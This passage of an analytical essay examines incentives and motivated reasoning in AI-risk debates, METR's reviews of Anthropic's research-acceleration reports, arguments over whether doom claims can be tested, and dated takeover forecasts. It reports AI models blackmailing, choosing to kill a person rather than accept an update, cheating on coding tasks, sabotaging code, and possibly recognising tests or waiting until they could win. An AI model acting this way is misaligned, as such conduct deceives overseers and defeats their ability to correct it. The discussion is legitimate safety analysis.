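Coxon described colleagues who stayed as resigned to the race and trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible. This is one former employee's account of other people's motives. Some of them may think the risk is lower than Coxon does, or know of decisions their objections changed. An employee deciding whether to stay could ask for examples of such decisions. Someone who can't name any after several years has less reason to believe their influence justifies taking the salary, though a company may drop a bad idea early because it expects safety staff to object.

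Bengio also has an interest in the answer. The same essay promotes LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI, and says that what it lacks is "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. The head of an organisation that needs staff is likely to see the merits of leaving its competitors, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. Someone who believed the companies were reckless might well found an alternative.

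### Who can fire the critics?

Critics of AI companies often work for foundations, campaign groups or research institutes, and Prendergast's model applies there too. A grant officer judging a report on the risk of catastrophe can't compare it with the outcome, so they compare it with their own impression of the risk. Applicants may find that impression easier to guess than employees find a manager's, because funders often publish their views on AI to explain what they support. If renewal of the grant depends on the officer's opinion, a report that contradicts the funder puts next year's salaries at risk.

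The equivalent of flat pay would be a long grant that the funder can't withdraw over a conclusion it dislikes. As with flat pay, guaranteed money gives a group less reason to work hard. That drawback may be smaller for people who chose the work because they believe in it, and equally so for safety teams inside companies. But company staff often also hold shares, which gives them a reason to avoid damaging the company even if no manager rewards them for agreeing.

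A critic's friendships are harder to protect than their pay. In a close community, people judge one another's good sense partly by whether they agree, as in the version of the model where a boss compares employees' answers. Suppose an analyst at a campaign group concludes that a company's safety plan is adequate. Even without being dismissed, the analyst could suffer for it if colleagues stop asking for their opinion and friends begin to wonder about their motives. The analyst may then leave quietly, and outsiders would have even less to examine than they do in OpenAI's case.

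Outside evaluators depend on the companies they examine for access to models and records. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. Dependence on OpenAI could explain that, but so could ordinary reluctance to discuss another organisation's staff. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's risk report and criticised it for understating how much AI was speeding up research.

Critics contradict one another in public. Soares attacked the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, and Mowshowitz, who had praised it, replied that part of the attack was too harsh. But both already believed that AI could kill everyone, and were arguing about how bluntly to say so. A critic risks little by disagreeing in this way, much as an employee risks little by signing a letter that the chief executive has signed. A campaign group would give stronger evidence of independence if it kept employing an analyst who argued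 publicly that a company's plan was sound.

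## How do planners come to believe their own defence of a plan?

A strategist whose job, friends and funding are all secure can still overrate a plan after years of wanting it to work, and a critic who has spent as long attacking the plan can overrate its faults, even if neither is trying to please anyone. To explain how such beliefs form, Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished wanting an accurate answer, whatever it is, from wanting a particular answer.

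According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion accept it only if they find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but their search for one is biased. Students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their past successes than their failures, then work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work. They don't notice that they would have remembered different things if they had wanted a different conclusion.

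Planners can overestimate a plan's chances even when every fact in their defence of it is true. Suppose a planner has learned five facts in favour of a plan and five against, each of which should shift the odds by a factor of 1.5. Together they leave the plan with a 50% chance of working. If the planner recalls all five favourable facts but only three of the others, the odds become 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. A critic who forgets only two of the favourable facts arrives at 31%. A colleague who checked either list for errors would not find the bias, because it comes from the facts left out.

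A visible outcome is much harder to leave out. Suppose the plan goes ahead and something happens that is 20 times likelier if the plan was bad. The planner's odds that the plan is good fall from 2.25 to 0.11, a probability of about 10%, even with the same lopsided memory. Kunda points out that people often accept unwelcome conclusions when they meet strong arguments for them. So people can justify a wider range of conclusions where outcomes are missing, as they usually are in AI strategy.

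Psychologists argued for years over whether motives were needed to explain self-serving conclusions. Critics in the 1970s said that people might reach such conclusions just because they fitted what those people already believed. The same objection applies to AI strategists. Before he helped found an AI company, Amodei presumably already thought that a careful one could reduce the danger, and people who join campaigns against AI companies were presumably worried before they joined. To separate the effect of a motive from that of an earlier belief, a researcher would have to assign motives at random.

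### Debaters who drew their side by lot

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports field experiments at international debating competitions, which randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a topical motion. The 2019 version of the paper describes two such competitions, where debaters learned their side shortly before the debate. The researchers asked them about facts relevant to the motion, their attitudes and their confidence in their side's position, and rewarded truthful answers.

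Debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they were assigned, and they became more confident in that side. Sides were assigned at random, so earlier beliefs can't explain the difference between the two groups. The shift happened before the debates began, which suggests that preparing a case was enough to produce it.

The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted despite an hour of debate in which each side heard the other's arguments, and despite a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy. If debaters had privately kept their old views and reported new ones to look consistent, the larger reward should have led them to report the old views. It didn't, so most of them had probably persuaded themselves.

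The effect could be larger or smaller in planners than in debaters. A debater may argue the opposite side in the next round and knows that the assignment was arbitrary. A company's policy staff defend the same plan for years, among colleagues who do the same, and may hold shares whose value depends on it. But planners have time to learn things that contradict the plan, and far more reason than debaters to care about being wrong. The planner most like a debater is a new employee whose first task is to write the case for a position they had never considered, such as a company's objection to licensing or a campaign group's demand for a ban.

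The confidence result also suggests a check that doesn't require waiting for an outcome, which is to ask a planner and a critic separately how likely a neutral panel is to find their own argument stronger. If one says 70% and the other 65%, the figures add up to 135%, so at least one of them is overconfident. The check doesn't show which one, and it measures confidence about persuading a panel, which is different from being right about AI.

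### Facing an audience before and after committing

Expecting to justify a judgment to others can make people think harder. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to do so relied less on first impressions when deciding a defendant's guilt in a simulated murder trial, and less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays. In another experiment, people read someone's answers to a personality test. Those who expected to justify their conclusions considered more possibilities, predicted the person's other answers more accurately, and were less overconfident.

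The warning reduced bias when people heard it before they saw the evidence, but not when they heard it between seeing the evidence and giving their judgment.

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock drew a similar distinction. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. They can't guess what this audience wants to hear, so they prepare for several kinds of objections. People who must justify a commitment they have already made put their effort into defending it instead.

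Planners have usually committed to a plan long before a varied audience reads it. Amodei's November essay faced readers as far apart as Sacks, who saw regulatory capture, and Lifland, who wanted a much longer slowdown. But by then Amodei had spent years on Anthropic's strategy and had published a first essay on the same subject in September. Lifland also had an existing position to defend. The AI Futures Project had published its account of rapid, dangerous progress the year before, and the reply to Amodei took one day.

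Planners remain willing to change some parts of a plan for longer than others. Anthropic gave up the wording of its draft bill on state laws within days of the leak, perhaps because nobody had yet defended that wording in public. An organisation that wanted to keep its analysts open to changing their minds could tell them at the outset that unnamed reviewers with differing views would question them. If those reviewers saw only a finished draft, they might still catch errors, but it would be too late to change how the analysts read the evidence.

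Expecting scrutiny can also make judgment worse. Kunda describes an experiment in which people who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant information, so they made less extreme predictions. Someone who rightly thinks a company is 80% likely to break a promise might lower that estimate to 65% after reading ten pages about its history and offices. A long plan full of irrelevant detail could have this effect on its most conscientious readers.

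### Explaining away a failed prediction

Even a clear failure leaves room for a defence. Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, drew on about 29,000 predictions from the 284 experts mentioned earlier. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise it, experts who strongly preferred definite answers were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own specialty and to balk at admitting mistakes. The book lists seven defences that experts used when events went against them. All seven are available to both sides in AI strategy, as these invented examples show:

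| Defence | Planner whose safeguard failed | Critic whose predicted disaster didn't come |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | The company never applied the rule as written | The company changed the plan before release |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | A rival stole the model | A chip shortage slowed everyone down |
| It almost happened | The monitor nearly caught the escape | One engineer noticed the fault just in time |
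| It will happen later | The treaty will follow the next election | The next generation of models will do it |
| Nobody can predict such things | Politics is too chaotic | Technology is too chaotic |
| It was the right mistake to make | Caution would have handed China the lead | Better to warn too loudly than too late |
| The unlikely thing happened | We gave failure a 5% chance | We said 90%, which leaves 10% |

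Any of these defences can be true. For example, the race to the cheapest audit that Bullock predicted may never happen because Anthropic changed its proposal. But an author who uses a defence only after failures deserves less trust than one who also uses it after successes. A planner who blames a failure on bad luck should be willing to credit a success to good luck. Likewise, a critic who points out that a disaster almost happened should admit when a correct warning was almost wrong.

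The last defence is the easiest to check if there are several predictions. A single miss doesn't show that someone who gave 90% was overconfident. But if the predictions are independent, someone whose 90% confidence is justified will miss four or more out of five only about once in 2,200 attempts. The "later" defence is harder to check unless the author gave a date, and it matters most in the dispute over predictions of human extinction.

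### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic reports on the risks of its own models, and METR reviews what those reports conclude about AI doing AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the report's evidence didn't support it. Among other faults, a staff survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

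In its next report, in August, Anthropic admitted some unwelcome things. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read a private version that was less definite. That version put the central estimate just below two, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

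A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

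In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

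That criticism seems fair. Suppose the company's central estimate was 1.95, with uncertainty as wide as METR's later range of 1.3 to 3. If that range had a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. The company's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower this somewhat. Even so, few readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that the claim had close to even odds of being wrong.

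The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The assessment is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, a combined score on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

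Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. By then, Anthropic had told investors in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that the company was past the threshold.

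METR's headline figure doesn't show that the August wording was motivated reasoning, although a company that wants to keep building would prefer to be below its own threshold. The figure describes October, after Anthropic had built newer models, while the August report covered models from July. The two also measured different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's claim as a comparison with how fast its research would go without AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress had doubled, AI's share of the increase would be 0.8, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By that estimate, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still have been right in October.

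People with no stake in Anthropic's plan also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not foreseen much, and noted that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their error is easier to excuse because they lacked the company's internal data, but it shows that people could underestimate the speed-up without wanting to protect Anthropic.

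The private version of the report is evidence against self-persuasion in particular. If Anthropic's authors had convinced themselves that the factor was below two, they would be unlikely to have written privately that it might be above two. The difference between the versions looks more like a choice about what to tell the public, which could come from caution, commercial secrecy or a wish to look safe. The company also had a reason to report a higher factor, because it was preparing to sell shares and some investors would have welcomed news that its research had doubled in speed.

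METR has interests of its own. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but said it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. An evaluator also gets more attention for finding a dramatic acceleration than for finding none. Defensible analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, so both calm and alarmed readers can find a credible figure to support their view.

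Cotra's essay shows how easily loose evidence can seem to support an estimate. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require AI to make researchers four to nine times faster, then raises this to perhaps ten because discoveries get harder. The essay says this "lines up surprisingly well" with Anthropic staff reports that AI makes them about 12 times faster. But the staff figure came from informal polls answered with emoji, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A figure of six would have seemed to fit almost as well. Cotra does say the estimate is very uncertain.

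A longer record would help to separate bias from ordinary error. METR's criticisms of the February and August reports both concern claims that leaned towards less danger, but if errors are equally likely to fall either way, two in a row will lean that way a quarter of the time. Eight or more out of ten would do so only about 5% of the time, but a sincere belief that progress is steady could produce the same pattern. The debating experiments suggest a better test. Anthropic could randomly assign half its analysts to write the case that the company has crossed a threshold and half to write the case that it hasn't, then ask each analyst privately for their own estimate. If the two groups' estimates differed by more than chance would explain, the gap would measure how far writing the case had changed their beliefs.

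## Can a prediction that AI will destroy humanity be tested, or rewarded if it is right?

A critic who predicts a disaster without giving a date can always say that it will happen later. Opponents make this complaint most often about doom claims, which are usually confident predictions that advanced AI will kill humanity or permanently disempower it. The best-known is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version from their institute, MIRI, says that if researchers build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything) with anything like today's understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

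Opponents call such claims unfalsifiable, but they use the word for three different complaints. Some mean that no possible event would count against the claim. That isn't true of MIRI's claim, which would be wrong if a company built superintelligence by current methods and people were still living normally decades later. In a similar test, traders in the Manifold prediction market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* bet on whether Yudkowsky will clearly admit error within two years of the economy becoming mostly automated.

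Others make the stronger complaint that nothing can count against the claim until superintelligence exists, when the answer may come too late to be useful. Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. But they predict extinction only if somebody builds superintelligence, so years without it don't count against their prediction. Each year of survival would count against a prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years, with each year equally likely. A reader who gave that prediction a 50% chance, against a rival view that it will never happen, should lower it to 33% after five years without extinction (0.25 / 0.75).

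The remaining complaint is that believers reinterpret whatever happens as what they expected. Vague theories make this easier, but people can do it with precise ones too. The remedy is to write predictions down beforehand.

### The case from Mechanize

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of predicting nothing in advance and explaining everything afterwards. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI, and their essay begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They would lose business if governments stopped the race to superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares urge in their book. Yudkowsky and Soares have that book to sell and an institute that appeals to people who fear extinction, but neither side's interests affect whether the theory makes predictions.

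Barnett and colleagues want a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that can also be tested on today's systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence. In the book they found parables, a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and an analogy with evolution. The analogy is that evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people invented birth control, so an AI trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something else. They reply that evolution can select only genes, which contain none of what a person learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, and its results are fairly predictable. For example, children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will mostly condemn it too.

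They also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, though they think the theory would naturally predict such plotting. This conflicts with the charge in their title that the theory can't be tested. They can make either charge against a given version of the theory, but not both, because the lack of plotting counts against it only if it predicts plotting by today's AI, and that prediction would make it testable.

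### Six cases that both sides claim

In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and blackmailed in tests.
- Models from several companies chose to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks.
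- Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered users excessively after an update.
- Several chatbots fed users' delusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this behavior is to be expected if training gives AI "alien drives" that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues answer that every example is "distinctly human, not alien", since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human.

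The two sides are comparing different pairs of theories. Suppose a reader considers three theories equally likely: AI is easy to make nice, it has alien drives, or it has human ones. Suppose also that misbehaviour like this had a 20% chance under the first theory and an 80% chance under each of the others (invented figures). After reading the list, the reader should give 11% to the first theory and 44% to each of the others. Yudkowsky and Soares are then right that the list counts against the companies' reassurances, and Barnett and colleagues are right that it doesn't favour alien drives over human ones.

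Odder behaviour would better distinguish the two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K., who answered the Mechanize essay line by line, adds an older ChatGPT model's obsession with spirals. But strangeness isn't the same as danger. In the discussion under a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter called the alien question a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. The essay's answer is that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans should also accept AI that is morally similar to them. The dispute is then about how safe it would be to give a humanlike mind enormous power, which the six cases can't settle.

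Anthropic has since looked for the cause of the blackmail, which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) revisit in *Teaching Claude Why*. According to The Next Web (2026), the company's researchers believe the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This explanation doesn't clearly favour either side, because people wrote that text but it is about machines.

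The blackmail case also reached the public partly because it was striking. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Yudkowsky and Soares note that Claude supplies the most laboratory examples because Anthropic does the most testing of this kind. Scenarios chosen for their effect on an audience can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

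### Evidence has to be able to go both ways

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly talk is "not very much evidence" of friendliness, because its developers trained it to talk that way, yet they count misbehaviour in their favour. This may look like cheating, but it can be consistent. Take a reader who gives the doom theory a 50% chance. Suppose friendly behaviour has a probability of 0.90 if the theory is true and 0.98 if a more optimistic rival is true. The reader's belief in doom becomes:

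After friendly behaviour: (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 48%  
After unfriendly behaviour: (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 83%

Unfriendly behaviour would raise the reader's belief in the theory from 50% to 83.3%, while friendly behaviour would lower it only to 47.9%. These changes must balance when weighted by how likely each behaviour is. The reader expects friendly behaviour 94% of the time, and 0.94 × 47.9% + 0.06 × 83.3% ≈ 50%. Nobody can reasonably expect in advance that the evidence will strengthen a theory whatever it turns out to be, so a believer who would go up to 83% if an AI misbehaved has to accept the small drop when it behaves well.

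Each observation of friendly behaviour lowers belief in doom only slightly, but ten independent ones would lower it from 50% to 30%. A million conversations with one chatbot amount to far fewer than a million independent observations, because they all reflect the same training. Observing a model built by a new method, or one with much more freedom to act, comes closer to a fresh test.

The same rule applies to Barnett and colleagues. If the absence of plotting is evidence against doom, then catching an AI in a serious plot would have to be evidence for it, and they couldn't dismiss the plot as something a human might do. They compare suspecting a friendly AI to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison would be closer if the company had spent months training the colleague to bring cookies. The cookies would then be weaker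 evidence of generosity, but they still wouldn't be evidence of a plan to poison anyone.

### A first attempt that nobody can rehearse

The main reply to Mechanize is that the crucial test can happen only once. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but need them to work on the first try after that. S.K. adds that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so the fact that none has tried shows little about whether a more capable one would.

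Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They expect AI to pass through a middle range in which, like Microsoft, it would be hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world, and in which developers can observe problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AI to captive dragons, which will turn on their owners once they are fully grown, however slowly they grow. The two sides disagree about what a moderately powerful AI with bad aims would do. Developers would get warnings if it acted on those aims early and clumsily, but if it waited until it was sure of winning, they would see no trouble in the middle range whether or not its aims were bad, and people would be more reassured than they should be.

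A claim can be hard to test and still be true. One commenter on the Mechanize essay argued that arguments about future AI have to be partly logical, and that when researchers demonstrate a dangerous behaviour, people dismiss the demonstration as artificial. The complaint is fair, but a logical argument is only as certain as its premises, and premises about what training does to a neural network are empirical. If a claim is hard to test, we should be less confident that it is true or that it is false, which counts equally against putting the chance of extinction at 95% or at one in a million.

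### Is "unfalsifiable" a fair word?

Barnett had made a similar complaint in 2024. He believed several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while his own estimate was below 20%. He argued that anyone whose model justified such confidence should be able to predict something new about the years before doom. Yudkowsky has answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, will beat a human player, even though nobody can predict its moves. Sceptics replied that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike can also say where the asteroid will be before it hits.

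Both examples are sound, but they rest on evidence that doom claims lack. People know that Stockfish will win because chess programs have beaten people many times, and astronomers have tested their theory of orbits for centuries. Barnett said he had seen no comparable reason to expect one particular end point for AI.

Kokotajlo objected to the word "unfalsifiable" because he sees falsifiability as a relation between two theories. If a doom theory and its rival predict the same things until it is too late, he argued, neither can be tested against the other, and it makes no sense to criticize only one of them for it. Another participant answered that sometimes only one of two opposing claims can be falsified. "Jesus will come again" has no deadline, so no uneventful day refutes it, but "Jesus will not come again" could be refuted tomorrow. Kokotajlo replied that each uneventful day is still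 slight evidence against the first claim.

Barnett and Kokotajlo were using the word in different senses. In the ordinary sense, which Barnett was using, a single event can refute "never", but no single event can refute "some day". Kokotajlo is right in another sense, because evidence that shifts belief away from one of two rival theories always shifts it towards the other. If two theories agree about everything observable so far, neither has been tested against the other. Barnett can still prefer the optimistic one because earlier technologies turned out well, but that is an argument about the prior, meaning how likely each theory was before any testing, and its strength depends on how much AI resembles those technologies.

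Barnett also said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's own views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo answered that his views were similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. People who expect a catastrophe can therefore make checkable claims about the years leading up to it. Accurate predictions about those years are only indirect evidence that the catastrophe will follow, since a forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about what goals it will have.

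### Can the optimists' claim fail a test?

Barnett and colleagues think developers can keep AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, though no one found a complete solution. This is good evidence that developers can fix many faults in AI systems that can't resist correction.

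As a prediction about superintelligence, however, the claim is open to the same complaint as the doom theory. Iteration can be said to have worked whether a new model behaves well or badly, because bad behavior gives developers a problem to fix. A year after the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. An optimist can reply that the testers caught these failures, and a pessimist can reply that new ones keep appearing. Neither reply means much unless the person making it said beforehand how many new failures to expect.

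Developers could test something closer to the real disagreement by settling on their safety methods before training a model, then measuring how often it misbehaves in situations that nobody used in training or in designing those methods. Optimists should expect this first-try failure rate to fall as models become more capable, and pessimists should be less sure. Suppose optimists put the chance of a fall from one generation to the next at 80%, and pessimists put it at 40%. If the results are independent, three falls in a row would raise an undecided reader's belief in the optimists' view from 50% to 89%, and three generations without a fall would lower it to about 4%.

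Even this test would miss an AI that behaves well because it recognises the test, and S.K. thinks the best models probably can recognise tests. The test also would not cover AIs capable of winning a fight. But both sides would have to state what they expect while there is still time to learn from the result.

### Only survivors can keep score

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI will cause extinction with probability *p* and announces *q*. If everyone dies, nobody calculates a Brier score. If humanity survives, the penalty is *q*². The expected penalty is therefore

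(1 − *p*)*q*²

which is lowest when *q* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. For someone who believes 90%:

Announcing 90%: 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081  
Announcing 50%: 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025  
Announcing 0%: 0

The risk of being proved wrong normally discourages forecasters from carelessly dismissing an event, but extinction would remove that penalty. The Manifold question has the same limitation, since it resolves as "N/A" if everyone dies within two years of the economy becoming mostly automated. That rule is sensible because nobody could collect in that case, but it means the market can only prove pessimists wrong.

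Forecasters who have always dismissed extinction deserve very little credit for having been right so far. If a reader thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, and one puts the chance of extinction at 0% and the other at 10%, humanity's survival should raise the reader's confidence in the first only from 50% to about 53% (1 / 1.9).

In practice, few people put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at zero to protect their Brier score, because audiences reward predictions in other ways and much sooner. Someone who writes a frightening book earns royalties and invitations now, an executive who reassures investors also benefits now, and neither has to return the money if they turn out to be wrong.

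### Lending against the end of the world

A bet can reward a correct pessimist if the optimist pays first. The economist Caplan published the terms of such a bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the $100 to use before then.

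Apart from its unusual condition, the bet is a loan. Repaying double after 13 years means paying a real interest rate of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year. A bank that lent Yudkowsky $100 at 2% above inflation would be owed about $129 in 2030, in 2017 dollars. Both debts disappear if AI kills everyone, so anyone who can borrow at a real rate below 5.5% would do better financially with an ordinary loan than with the bet, however certain they are of doom.

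Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet therefore reveals little about how likely he thinks it is that AI will destroy humanity. He may have been unable to borrow at a low interest rate, or he may have wanted something else. According to the terms, he was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from ending, which was presumably half a joke. Caplan's own estimate doesn't affect whether the bet is worthwhile for him, because his other investments would be just as worthless after the apocalypse. Caplan describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

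In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes a second bet, this time with Greg Colbourn. Caplan pays $250 upfront, and Colbourn repays $500, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to the same deadline as in the first bet. With less than four years to run, that implies a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Colbourn had already made a €10,000 bet that runs to the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the other party to that bet guesses that the annual risk of extinction is one in ten million, while Colbourn puts the chance of doom at about 90% once AGI arrives, which he expects within five years. A sceptic who thought the risk was 5% might have taken the same bet, so its terms don't show how far apart the two are.

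Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks a serious believer would do. This is some evidence that people don't fully act on what they say, but there are other explanations. Someone who sees a 50% chance of doom by 2030 also sees a 50% chance of having to repay the loan. They may prefer to spend their money on preventing the disaster. Lenders also want income and security, and one participant in the discussion of the €10,000 bet could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest.

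Larger stakes would make the bets more informative but harder to enforce. An optimist who hands over $1 million needs to know that the pessimist can repay $2 million if humanity survives. If the pessimist locks that sum away as a guarantee, they have less to spend before the predicted catastrophe than if they had never bet. They could instead offer a house as collateral and keep living in it, but an ordinary mortgage would probably be a cheaper way to borrow.

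Under the 2017 terms of the bet, Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI rules them. Yudkowsky would then have to pay in a world almost as bad as the one he feared.

### A warning with a date

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, opened the first of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" before the end of 2029. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that you, he or Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but such a takeover could leave people alive to admit that he was right.

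The deadline is what Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, picked out in the headline, as a "three-year alarm bell". By November 2029 the warning will have either come true or expired, so Christiano can't simply say that the disaster will come later. How much an uneventful three years should count against him depends on what "high" meant. The table shows the effect on a reader who begins evenly split between Christiano's estimate and a sceptic's 1%:

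| If "high risk" meant | Brier penalty if there is no takeover | Reader's belief in Christiano's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 48% |
| 25% | 0.06 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 9% |

Christiano said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it. If they do, he still considers the risk exceptionally high, but he gives no number for that case in Wells's account. A coin flip is a bolder claim than "high risk" and easier to score, but only if people can agree in 2029 on whether development went as fast as possible. It isn't clear whether a 60-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would be enough to void the forecast.

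A week later he gave a shorter-range estimate, speaking as a private citizen although he had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. A steady 10% a year would add up to 27% over three years, well below his earlier estimate of 50%, although a listener who heard only "high risk" could have understood either figure. The two estimates can both be right, because only the earlier one assumes full speed and because he expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

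Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. People will be able to check this by November 2027, whether or not anything terrible has happened, provided they can agree on what counts as superintelligence. If none has appeared, his penalty will be only 0.11, so even this claim alone will be weak evidence about his judgement.

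Headlines can misstate a forecast. Wells's article attributes the line "AI will probably kill most of us" to a top researcher. Christiano said only that an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die, and the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below one half. If he is wrong, the public may judge him by the headline.

Christiano's estimate does seem to respond to evidence, which is what Barnett found missing at MIRI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Longterm Wiki records his earlier estimate of a takeover as 22%, with no deadline. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he attributed his change of mind to hundreds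 of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings. If those results raised his estimate, a year without such results should have lowered it.

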